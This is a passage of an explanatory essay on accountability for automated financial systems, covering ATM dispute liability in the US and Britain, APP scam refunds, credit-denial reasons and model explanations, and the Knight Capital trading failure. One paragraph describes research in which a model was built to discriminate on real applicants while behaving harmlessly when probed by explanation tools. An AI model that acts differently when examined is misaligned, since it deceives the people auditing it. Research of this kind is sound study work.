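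Customers get more time if they have a good reason for the delay, such as a hospital stay or extended travel. The dollar amounts have not changed since 1978. The statute's literal wording would have let a bank charge the customer up to $50 for every withdrawal a thief made with one stolen card. The Federal Reserve (1978) thought Congress had not intended this and drafted its rules to prevent it.

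If the dispute reaches court, the bank must prove that the transfer was authorised. If it was not, the bank must prove that the customer meets the conditions for bearing part of the loss and that it gave her the required information about liability. The current regulation, eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, still does not allow a bank to hold a customer liable for an unauthorised transfer unless it has made those disclosures.

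The Act also makes small claims worth bringing. A bank that violates the Act can owe the customer her actual loss, an additional $100 to $1,000, and her lawyer's fees. A court can triple the damages if the bank failed to give provisional credit in time and did not investigate in good faith. Congress barred banks from using contracts to take these rights away.

### What decided the New York cases

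The Act's liability limits and burden of proof took effect on 8 February 1979, but most of the Act did not apply until 10 May 1980. Judd's disputed withdrawals took place in February and March 1980. By then the law required Citibank to prove that she had authorised them, but not yet to give her provisional credit.

Marmarellis decided the case in November 1980 as if the Act did not exist. He cited the Commission's recommendations with approval but did not apply them, and wrote that he looked forward to legislation on the subject. He left the burden of proof on Judd, who met it with her own credible testimony and the bank's admission about malfunctions. The case is therefore weak evidence of the effect of the 1978 rule. A less convincing witness, or one without a letter from her employer, could easily have lost.

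Anderson calls *Judd* a landmark and says that American banks have since had to refund a disputed debit within 30 days unless they can prove attempted fraud. He describes the practice roughly correctly but misstates the law. Congress created the duty, not a New York City civil court. The deadlines are ten business days and 45 days, and a bank can also win by proving that the customer authorised the withdrawal and honestly forgot it.

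Judge Thorpe did apply the Act in *Ognibene v. Citibank*. In August 1981, a man at the telephone between two cash machines pretended to talk to customer service while he watched Ognibene type his code. He then asked to borrow Ognibene's card to test the other machine, and used it to withdraw $400. Citibank argued that Ognibene had authorised the withdrawals by handing over his card. Thorpe disagreed because getting into the account also required the code, which Ognibene had never given to anyone.

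In this case the bank's records supported the customer's story. They showed his own $20 withdrawal at 5:41 p.m. and two $200 withdrawals from the neighbouring machine over the next two minutes. Citibank had known about the trick for some time and had put up small signs telling customers not to lend their cards, but the signs did not explain why. Thorpe held the bank responsible because it had set up the system and could make it safer. Citibank could not keep the $50 the Act allowed because it had not proved that it had given Ognibene the required disclosures.

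However, the Act's burden of proof covers withdrawals by someone else, while *Porter* was about a machine that charged the customer without paying out. The bank must investigate that kind of error too, but Lehner still expected the customer to bear the burden of proof in court. Porter won largely because Citibank's staff admitted that their machines were out of balance once or twice a week, though never by more than $100. Lehner acknowledged that some courts feared a flood of fraudulent claims, but replied that the same fear exists in many areas of law and courts had coped with it.

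### Phantom withdrawals in Britain

British banks around 1990 took the opposite position, telling customers that a cash-machine debit could appear on an account only if someone had used the customer's own card and PIN. By that reasoning, a customer who denied a withdrawal was lying, mistaken, or the victim of a friend or relative, in which case she had been careless with her PIN. Customers and the press called these disputed debits "phantom withdrawals".

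A new code of banking practice then put the burden of proof on the banks. According to Anderson, this changed very little, because banks thought they could meet it by stating that their computers had been working and that they knew of no fraud at that time and place. For the code to protect customers, someone other than the bank had to decide what counted as proof.

Some disputes became criminal cases, in which the prosecution must prove guilt. In Plymouth, police charged Norma Hendy with theft after money disappeared from a colleague's account. Staff at their company took turns going to the cash machine for one another, so many people knew the colleague's PIN. The main evidence against Hendy was that the colleague's purse had been in her car all day, but the car was unlocked and everyone knew the purse was there. The bank said that only the colleague's card and PIN could have produced the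 withdrawal, although bank staff with extra cards and outsiders with forged ones had both stolen from its customers. Anderson, who advised the defence, demanded the bank's security manuals and audit reports. The bank refused, and the court acquitted Hendy.

A similar case in Great Yarmouth collapsed the same way. Philip De Mott, a taxi driver, was accused of stealing £50 from a colleague, and his employers were so sure of his innocence that they asked the court to let him keep working while on bail. When the defence demanded evidence for the bank's claims about its security, the bank backed down.

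These outcomes depended on expert help, and other defendants fared worse. Janet Bagwell admitted a theft she had not committed because her solicitor thought she had little chance of winning. The bank later turned out to be at fault. In another case, a police constable was tried for attempted deception after he complained about six withdrawals totalling £460. The manager who testified for the bank had written its system twenty years earlier and still ran it. Programmers changed the software as often as twice a week, and the bank had not investigated another 150 to 200 disputed transactions. Magistrates still convicted the constable in February 1994, and an appeal did not clear him until 1996.

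To estimate how often such disputes might arise, Anderson started from the banks' admitted error rate of 1 in 34,000. Britain had about a billion cash-machine transactions a year, so he put the number of phantom withdrawals and other malfunctions at about 30,000 a year, or 80 a day. He estimated that if 10,000 customers noticed an error and the banks denied liability, a few hundred of these disputes would reach the police.

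The last two steps are guesses, and the 30,000 includes faults that may not have cost customers anything. But the calculation exposes a mistake in the banks' reasoning. If only one transaction in 34,000 goes wrong, a transaction chosen at random is almost certainly correct, but disputed transactions are not a random sample, because customers are much more likely to complain about the ones that went wrong. To judge a complaint, a bank needs to know how the number of genuine errors compares with the number of false or mistaken denials, which it can't work out from the overall error rate.

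Demands for security documents help guilty defendants as much as innocent ones. Scotland Yard's organised crime squad worried that banks' inability to support their computer records could seriously hinder police work.

### One disputed withdrawal under each system

Suppose a customer's statement shows a $600 cash withdrawal that she says she did not make. Her card is still in her purse, and she calls the bank the same day. The bank's log records a valid card and the correct PIN, but not who used them.

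Under the American Act, the bank must either decide the case within ten business days or credit her account. It can hold back the $50 she might owe, so she has at least $550 to spend while the bank investigates. If the bank rejects her claim, it can take the money back, but it must give her its reasons and copies of its evidence. She can then sue, and if the judge finds the two sides equally believable, the bank has failed to prove its case and she loses no more than $50.

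In Britain around 1990, the bank would probably have answered a customer with the equivalent dispute by sending a letter saying that its system could not be wrong. She would have had to sue without getting any money back in the meantime, and to find the fault in a system she had no access to. If she could not find it, she would have lost the whole $600. She would also have run a small risk of prosecution by pressing her complaint.

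Her liability depends more on the details if the withdrawal followed a theft. Suppose she notices on Monday that her card is gone, a thief withdraws the $600 on Friday, and she tells the bank the following Monday. The American bank can make her bear up to $500 of the loss if it proves that a prompt report would have stopped the withdrawal. If she had reported the theft on Tuesday, she would have owed at most $50, even if she had written her PIN on the card. The Commission's proposal would have let the bank hold her liable for writing the PIN down, however quickly she reported the theft.

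### Whether liability improved American security

Anderson found that British banks had invested more in security than American banks, even though American banks' greater liability should have given them more reason to do so. British banks and building societies handled PINs in tamper-resistant hardware, while most American banks only encrypted them in software. He concluded that British banks bought the hardware mainly so that they could point to it when fighting customers' claims. American banks would have gained only the actual security, which they generally thought was not worth the price.

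American banks did spend money on evidence where it was likely to be worth the expense. In places with more crime, such as New York and Los Angeles, they used cameras at cash machines to settle disputes. A photograph shows who was at the machine, which a PIN cannot do, and a judge can understand it without an expert. This is the best support for the idea that those who are liable for losses keep good records. But most banks had little reason to install cameras, because customers' false claims cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year.

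That figure, from a 1991 trade article, is weaker evidence than it looks. A bank that refunds small claims without investigating them cannot know how many were false. The figure is also an average per bank, and the United States had thousands of banks, so the national total could have been large. Even so, it counts against the British bankers' prediction that refunding customers who complained would start an avalanche of fraud.

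Nobody seems to have collected the data that would settle the question, such as how often banks in each country wrongly charged their customers or how many disputes they could resolve from their records. OTA complained in 1982 that crime in electronic payments was hard to measure because banks underreported it. Anderson's comparison relied on his own research and his work as an expert witness, mostly for people in dispute with banks.

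The two countries also differed in more than liability. The American Act directly required receipts, statements and investigations, so some of the better evidence existed because the law required it, not because banks feared losing disputes. American customers could recover their lawyers' fees, whereas British defendants struggled to get legal aid for expert witnesses. The contrast supports the American rule as a way to protect customers, but only modestly supports the claim that the rule produces good records.

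### Payments that customers are tricked into making

Ognibene never typed his code into the second machine, so the law treated the withdrawals as unauthorised. If the thief had persuaded him to withdraw the $400 himself and hand it over, the outcome would probably have been different. The Act defines an unauthorised transfer as one made by someone other than the customer, without actual authority and with no benefit to the customer. This definition does not cover a customer who sends her savings to a fraudster posing as her bank. The bank can easily prove that she gave the instruction, so putting the burden of proof on the bank does not help her.

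The Act also excludes most wire transfers, though the extent of the exclusion is disputed. In January 2025 a federal court let New York's attorney general proceed with a lawsuit against Citibank on that point (ABA Banking Journal, *Southern District of New York declines to dismiss N.Y. attorney general’s EFTA lawsuit*, 2025).

Britain calls these cases authorised push payment scams, and consumers lost £460 million to them in 2023. Many large banks had signed a voluntary refund code that covered about 90% of the relevant transactions by 2022. In 2023 the code's members repaid 68% of their customers' losses, while most other firms repaid 17%.

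Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. A firm can deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who did not take enough care, which The Independent calls gross negligence in *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year of new reimbursement rules*. Neither exception applies to customers whose vulnerability made it harder to protect themselves. The rule covers domestic bank transfers, but not international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or ordinary disputes with a seller.

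Firms no longer gain anything by proving that the customer made the payment. The rule also makes the receiving firm pay because it gave the fraudster or an accomplice an account, even though it has no contract with the victim.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the British regulator, reviewed the rule's first year using data from 23 firms that handle 95% of the payments concerned. The value of scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, equivalent to £73 million a year. The share of losses that victims got back rose from 54% to 65%.

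Before the rule, code members already refunded many of their customers, but other sending firms generally did not, and receiving firms rarely paid anything. If liability changes behaviour, the biggest changes should have been at firms outside the code and in checks on incoming money. Frontier Economics found this pattern. One firm outside the code said the prospect of paying refunds had led its chief executive to review its fraud controls. It then introduced machine-learning models, better monitoring of incoming payments and the ability to hold suspicious ones, and its losses were about half what it had forecast.

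This is better evidence for the effect of liability than Anderson's comparison, because it follows the same firms before and after a change that altered their incentives by different amounts. But the rule began everywhere at once, so the evaluators had no unaffected group for comparison and could not say how much of the fall it had caused. Some firms outside the code may have been catching up anyway. The main estimate also counts only scams that victims reported within six months, which leaves out many investment frauds. The trade body UK Finance reported more claims in 2025, but the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) points out that UK Finance counts claims when firms close them, not when the scams occur.

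Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, investigations and paperwork, leaving a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Scams using international payments also increased, and some fraudsters may have switched to these payments to avoid the new controls. If the rule caused all of that increase, and if scams that take longer to emerge fell as much as the others, the outcome would range from a net cost of £4 million to a net benefit of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the rule was probably worthwhile, because scams would likely have grown without it.

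Customers do not appear to have become careless. Only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, and firms rejected 3% of claims for lack of caution in the first 18 months, according to the PSR (2026). The PSR also reports that victims got back 88% of their losses, or £316 million. Its percentage is higher than Frontier's 65% mainly because it counts only claims that qualify under the rule.

The reimbursement rule made firms watch their own accounts more closely, but it did much less to connect their records. Sending firms recovered only 16% of the money in reimbursable claims. Firms still had trouble sharing data in real time, because a shared system is of little use until most firms join, and small firms doubted it would be worth the cost. Attempts to make data sharing compulsory have stalled.

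## Automated credit decisions and the case for giving reasons

Rules about who bears a loss work fairly well for payments, because a bank that wrongly takes $600 from a customer can put the money back. They are much less useful to someone whose loan application has failed, because she has lost an opportunity rather than money. She first needs to know why the lender refused her.

Supporters of requiring lenders to give applicants specific reasons argue that this makes a decision system accountable, provided applicants can dispute the data behind those reasons. An applicant may be the only person who knows that an unpaid bill in her file belongs to a cousin with the same name, while a regulator could read the same file and notice nothing wrong.

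The duty to explain can also affect lenders before anyone complains. In 1976 a Senate committee argued that lenders would be discouraged from discriminating only "if creditors know they must explain their decisions". Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* opens with this passage. The committee also expected the reasons to educate people. Someone who learned that a recent change of job had counted against her could wait and apply again. Like the burden of proof in payment disputes, the duty does not depend on any particular technology.

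### Credit bureaus and the first scorecards

By the 1950s most American cities had a credit bureau, which sold lenders reports on local people's debts and payments. Some of the larger reporting companies also sent investigators to ask neighbours about a person's drinking or home life, mainly for insurers. A loan officer read the report and the application form, perhaps interviewed the applicant, and used his own judgment to decide whether to lend.

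The engineer William Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded a company in 1956 to replace some of that judgment with statistics, and sold their first credit scoring system two years later. They compared a lender's past customers who had repaid with those who had not, and worked out which facts on the application form best separated the two groups. They gave each answer a number of points, which a clerk could add up with a pencil, refusing anyone whose total fell below a cut-off. From the mid-1960s, credit bureaus also began moving their files onto computers, so lenders could much more quickly check people they had never met.

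No federal law required lenders to tell refused applicants the reason or to mention that they had consulted a credit bureau, and bureaus' contracts commonly forbade lenders to show applicants their credit reports. Some people did not know that a file on them existed.

### From a right to see the file to a right to reasons

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 required a lender that refused credit because of a credit bureau's report to give the applicant the bureau's name and address. She could then learn the substance of her file and dispute anything she thought was wrong. The bureau had to investigate and delete whatever it could not verify. But the lender did not have to tell her which of the possibly dozens of entries in her file had led to the refusal.

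The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 began as a ban on discrimination by sex or marital status. Rohner (1979), in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, traces how the duty to give reasons grew out of it. When the Act took effect in October 1975, the first version of Regulation B, the Federal Reserve's detailed rules under the Act, required lenders to give refused applicants reasons on request. In 1976 Congress put a stronger duty to give "specific reasons" into the Act itself and extended the ban to discrimination by race, colour, religion, national origin, age and receipt of public assistance. These changes and a new Regulation B took effect on 23 March 1977.

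The two laws were supposed to work together. A government consumer office advised President Ford's staff, in a memo in the White House file *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976), that giving reasons would make the right to see a credit file more meaningful, because an applicant who knew why she had been turned down would know what to look for. The office also dismissed congressional worries about cost, because nearly all of these lenders already had to send notices under the 1970 Act. That argument held for the cost of mailing, but lenders would also have to work out the reasons, which turned out to be harder.

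Under the 1977 rules, which still apply with small changes, a lender generally has 30 days to tell an applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either include its reasons in the adverse action notice or tell her that she can ask for them. In that case, she has 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 days to reply. Lenders that handled no more than 150 applications in the previous year can give their reasons orally.

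Two early court cases, both under the older rules, tested what counted as a reason. In one, Exxon refused a credit card to an unmarried woman named Carroll without saying why. When she asked, it replied in a form letter that the credit bureau had little or no definite information about her. The court found this inadequate. Rohner suspected that Exxon only meant that she had no credit record, and he pointed out that the new Regulation B let lenders say so by ticking "no credit file" on a form.

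In the other case, Diners Club told an applicant named O'Quinn that the application did not have enough points. The court found a violation here too, and Regulation B now expressly rules out this answer. Every applicant whom a scorecard rejects has too few points, so the statement only restates the refusal. It doesn't give applicants any fact they can check against their records or anything they can change before applying again.

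O'Quinn recovered legal costs but no damages. Unlike the payments law, the credit law has no minimum award, although a court can add up to $10,000 in punitive damages. Rohner gave the lack of a minimum award as one reason the Act had produced only a handful of reported cases by 1979.

The required reasons can also explain very little. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over Regulation B from the Federal Reserve, and its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant's stay was too short or why that matters. If the scorecard gives points for the age of an applicant's car, the lender must list that factor even if the applicant can't see the connection to credit. Rohner wondered how long courts or Congress would accept reasons that amounted to being a carpenter who lived in an apartment and drove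 a large car.

### Choosing the main reasons from a scorecard

A lender must give the principal reasons for a refusal, though according to the commentary more than four are unlikely to help. A scorecard shows how many points each answer earned. Deciding which answers led to the refusal is harder, because the lender must first choose a standard of comparison.

Suppose a lender uses four factors and requires 110 points out of a possible 200. An applicant scores 95:

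| Factor | Maximum | Her points | Average applicant | Lost against maximum | Lost against average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of oldest credit account | 60 | 20 | 25 | 40 | 5 |
| Share of card limits in use | 50 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Record of paying on time | 55 | 35 | 50 | 20 | 15 |
| Time in current job | 35 | 20 | 18 | 15 | −2 |
| Total | 200 | 95 | 123 | 105 | 28 |

If the lender measures each factor against the maximum and gives the two largest as reasons, it will list the age of her oldest account and her use of her card limits. If it measures them against the average applicant, it will list her payment record and her use of her card limits, because the order of the top three factors is reversed.

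The methods differ because few people have very old accounts. Almost everyone loses a lot of points on that factor, so it barely explains why this applicant failed when others passed. Most people pay on time, so her 35 points for payment are unusually low.

The choice could determine whether she gets the loan. Suppose her low payment score comes from a missed payment that belongs to someone else. Correcting the error would raise that score to the average of 50 and her total to 110, which is just enough to pass. A letter that used the average would direct her to the part of her credit file that contains the error, but she might not look there if she received the other letter.

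Regulators first compared an applicant's points on each characteristic with the maximum available. In 1978 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Alden's, a Chicago mail-order company, which agreed to disclose the four characteristics on which an applicant fell furthest below the maximum. A settlement with Federated Department Stores that November used the same formula, and the company also paid $50,000 and contacted applicants it had previously rejected. Applied to the small scorecard above, the formula would list all four factors, including the applicant's time in her job, on which she beat the average.

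The current commentary names two acceptable methods, both based on averages. One compares the applicant with everyone who applied. The other compares her with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The second seems the better guide because those are the people she needs to resemble. A lender can use a different method if it produces substantially similar results, but the Alden's formula probably wouldn't in this example.

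### When the factors no longer add up

Each answer on a traditional scorecard adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, so the only difficulty in explaining a score is choosing what to compare the applicant with. In machine-learning models, the effect of one fact often depends on others. Suppose a model subtracts 30 points only if an applicant both uses most of her card limits and has recently changed jobs. Changing either fact would restore all 30 points, so each seems to account for 30 points, even though the total penalty is 30.

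One widely used technique, SHAP, introduces the facts one at a time in every possible order and averages the change that each makes. If the card use comes first, the score stays the same, and the job change then lowers it by 30 points. In the opposite order, the card use lowers it by 30. SHAP therefore assigns 15 points to each. This equal split is a reasonable convention, but it isn't part of the model. The lender must also choose what SHAP compares the applicant with, which brings back the problem of the maximum and the average.

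The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular on how the bureau interpreted the law, states that a lender must not use a model so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. It adds that a lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence. According to a footnote, explanations worked out after the decision only approximate the model, so lenders must be able to check how accurate they are.

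A second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), was about the checklists in Regulation B's sample forms. Lenders had been ticking the nearest printed reason when the true one was not on the list. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), the bureau said that lenders using AI could not rely on those lists in many circumstances. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague as the reason.

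Neither circular is in force as guidance. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The notice describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and gives general grounds for it, chiefly a new policy of issuing guidance only when it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) points out that none of these grounds concerns the merits of a particular document.

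The Act, Regulation B and the commentary on reasons remain in force, and the circulars mostly applied the wording of those rules to new models. A lender that cannot explain a refusal therefore still breaks the law. But the bureau announced that it would cut its enforcement to what statutes require, which leaves more enforcement to other regulators, the states and applicants' lawyers.

*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) is the one report of a reversal. It describes a "Circular 2026-03" of 5 May 2026 that holds lenders fully responsible for explaining machine-learning decisions. Liput runs a company that sells risk-management tools to the mortgage industry. His description closely matches Circular 2022-03, and a similar new circular would be surprising given the bureau's policy the year before, so he may have misdated the old one.

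### The European rulings on credit scores

European courts came to the same problem through data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect a person, and it entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In the *SCHUFA* case, a German who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau, how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, applicants could not have got an explanation from either company, because the lender did not know how the score worked and the bureau could say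 it had made no decision.

American law avoids this gap by making the lender responsible for giving the reasons. Ammermann (2013), in *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, lists what each notice must contain. When a lender relies on a bureau's report, it must tell the applicant that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. It must still give its own reasons, since it may have refused the applicant because of her income, which does not affect the score.

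In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice said more about what counts as an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear account of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used the personal data to reach its result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see.

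The court suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result. The applicant in the table could learn that 15 more points for paying on time would have been enough. This answers her most likely question, and the lender no longer has to choose between the maximum and the average. But 15 more points for card use would also have been enough, so the lender must still decide which change to mention.

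### Whether the explanations match the model

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a lender could get a false explanation from standard software. The researchers attacked two popular techniques that test a model by feeding it altered versions of a person's data. Many of these altered cases look unlike any real person, so the researchers built a model that discriminated against real people but switched to harmless behaviour when it recognised such a case. On a set of German credit records, the model decided by sex, but the explanations could point to an innocent factor.

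That took deliberate fraud, which is presumably rare. A more ordinary worry is that explanation methods disagree even when used honestly. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found that common techniques often differed on which facts mattered most to the same decision. The data scientists they consulted had no principled way of choosing between them. A lender could therefore choose the least embarrassing explanation and still believe it was telling the truth.

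The results from lending are more encouraging. In 2022, the research group FinRegLab and academics at Stanford tested explanation tools on credit models. Some tools reliably found the facts that drove refusals, although no single tool was best for every purpose. This suggests that lenders can check their approximations as the bureau demands, at least for some models.

Lenders could also avoid the problem by using models simple enough to explain exactly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that such models can often match the accuracy of opaque ones. Her team had built one for a credit-scoring competition. Her argument is strongest for data like a credit file, where each item has a clear meaning, and weaker for long records of individual purchases. If she is right about credit files, lenders can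 meet a strict duty to give reasons while losing little accuracy.

### Whether the notices help applicants

Disputing data can help only if some of the data are wrong. In an FTC study published in 2013, about 1,000 people checked their credit reports from the three national bureaus. About a quarter found an error that might affect their score, and 13% saw their score change after a dispute. For about 5%, the score rose enough that they could expect better loan terms. Participants had expert help reading their reports, so people acting alone would probably find and correct fewer errors.

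For most refused applicants, the data are right or nearly right, and a correction will not change the decision. The law still seems worthwhile for the minority who would get a different decision, since millions of people apply for credit every year and lenders have little reason to look for errors that make them too cautious.

There is less evidence that reasons teach people to manage credit better. Every American applicant has had a right to reasons since 1977, so researchers have no obvious comparison group. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) provides the closest good evidence, from an experiment with student loan borrowers. Borrowers who were reminded that they could view their credit scores had slightly fewer late payments. But they had not just been refused a loan, and they saw a score rather than a lender's reasons, so the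 result shows only that credit information can change behaviour a little.

The quality of the notices is a more obvious weakness. Ammermann, a Federal Reserve bank examiner, reports that violations often involve inaccurate, ambiguous or confusing reasons. In October 2020 the CFPB invited companies to design better notices. Consumer Compliance Outlook reports that some teams proposed telling applicants how to improve their chances next time, which the law does not require.

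An applicant's ability to check the data also depends on where the lender got it. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a lender that turns down an applicant after looking at her rental history. If the history came from a credit bureau, she can get a free copy of her report within 60 days and dispute it with the bureau. If it came from another outside source, she can ask the lender for the information it used, but she has no bureau to investigate any mistake.

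Colorado is about to fill part of this gap. From 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). They must also show refused applicants all the data the AI used and give them a way to correct mistakes.

### Discrimination that one letter cannot reveal

Besides its scoring formula, Alden's had a policy of automatically rejecting waitresses but not waiters. An accurate rejection letter would have given a waitress a specific reason, her occupation, and she would have had no error to correct. Only someone who compared her application with a waiter's could have seen the discrimination.

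Price differences are even harder to see from a single case. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* that Black and Latino borrowers paid over $450 million more a year in mortgage interest than other borrowers who posed the same risk to the lender. These borrowers got their loans, and a borrower who accepts the offered rate does not receive an adverse action notice.

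The pattern of a lender's decisions can also clear it of wrongdoing. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the new Apple Card had given him twenty times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Staff at Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, could not explain the difference to the couple. Other customers made similar complaints, and New York's Department of Financial Services opened an investigation.

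The department analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants in the state and found no unlawful discrimination, as it reported in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). The bank could identify the factors, such as credit scores, debts and missed payments, behind each limit that customers had complained about. Spouses who shared their finances could still have very different credit histories, for instance if one was only an additional user on the other's card. But the department criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

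The bank therefore had the reasons all along, but it was probably not required to give them. Card applicants rarely ask for a particular limit, so a low limit does not usually count as a refusal. Better letters would have spared the bank much of the anger, but they would not have proved that it treated women fairly, because a biased system could also have produced a plausible reason for each customer.

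Supporters of giving reasons can reply that the law has always provided other checks besides the letters. Lenders must generally keep consumers' applications and related records for 25 months after notifying the applicant of a decision, and business applications for 12. Congress also specified in 1976 that the Act does not stop a court from ordering a lender to reveal its standards for granting credit. The applicant can check her own data, and a regulator or an opposing lawyer can look for a pattern in the stored applications.

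In a case from the 1970s, the two checks worked together. A woman named Lawner sued Central Charge Service, a card company, claiming that its preference for applicants who had held their jobs for a long time worked against women. She dropped the suit after an analysis of the company's applications found no statistically significant bias. She had to know that length of employment mattered before she could suspect bias, and testing that suspicion required other people's applications.

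But the stored records have two weaknesses. In 1976 an applicant had two years to sue, and lenders had to keep her file for 25 months. Congress extended the time to sue to five years in 2010 but left the retention period unchanged, so a lender that has had no warning of a case can lawfully destroy the evidence while she can still sue. The files also usually omit race and sex, the facts that matter most in a discrimination case, because Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about them, to keep lenders from using the answers. Mortgage lenders must collect this information for monitoring, but for most other loans an analyst has to guess it from names and addresses.

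The federal government has also limited what can be proved from a pattern of lending decisions. Since 1977, Regulation B had recognised that a lender could break the law by using a neutral-looking standard that harmed a protected group much more than others and had no business justification. Lawyers call this disparate impact. In April 2026 the CFPB finalised a rule removing the provisions that supported such claims, as Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports. The rule, which took effect on 21 July, also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts lending programmes that for-profit companies design for disadvantaged groups.

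According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the overhaul was the first time in nearly 50 years that the regulator had taken the position that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development group sued on 29 October to overturn the change.

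The new rule does not change the duty to give reasons, so an applicant can still learn that her rental history counted against her. The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can stand in for characteristics that lenders are not allowed to consider, PYMNTS reports. Under the bureau's reading of the Act, someone who found such a pattern in a lender's files would also have to show that the lender intentionally treated people differently.

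## Trading limits and the case for stopping errors before they happen

A faulty trading program can ruin the firm that runs it before anyone checks its logs, whereas an applicant who is wrongly refused a loan can dispute her file and apply again. Supporters of limits on automated systems therefore argue that records, liability and explanations come too late when machines act this fast, and that the systems' power to act should be restricted.

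The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice a malfunction, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

Making the operator pay does not solve this, because the operator may not have the money. Yadav (2020) argues that trading firms can create risks far larger than they can save for in advance or pay for afterwards.

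A limit also works when no one can explain the order. A maximum order value blocks any larger order, whether it came from a typing mistake, old code or a learning program that its maker cannot predict.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker and trading firm that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges and other venues. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, traces the firm's failure back nine years.

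In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg, a function of the router, but left the code on its servers. Power Peg used a counter to determine when it had filled the customer's order and should stop sending small orders. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to a different point in the router's code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight updated its router for a new programme for small investors' orders at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, so the update was safe only if Knight removed the Power Peg code from every server. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a colleague to check the work.

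At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Once trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. Senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then started running Power Peg too.

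Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then the router had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in more than 397 million shares. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short about $3.15 billion. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

Investigators could reconstruct all this in detail, down to the missed server and the number of emails. Nobody doubted whose orders they were, and Knight bore its own loss. But the firm survived only because a group of investors put in $400 million within a week, and it merged with a rival, Getco, the following July. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades during the 45 minutes and the price moved by over 10%, so some other traders paid too much or sold too cheaply.

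Knight's history also counts against relying on liability alone. In October 2011 the firm lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live quotes. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders, despite this recent warning and a strong financial reason to prevent another error.

### The Market Access Rule

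The SEC already had a rule against this kind of failure. It adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

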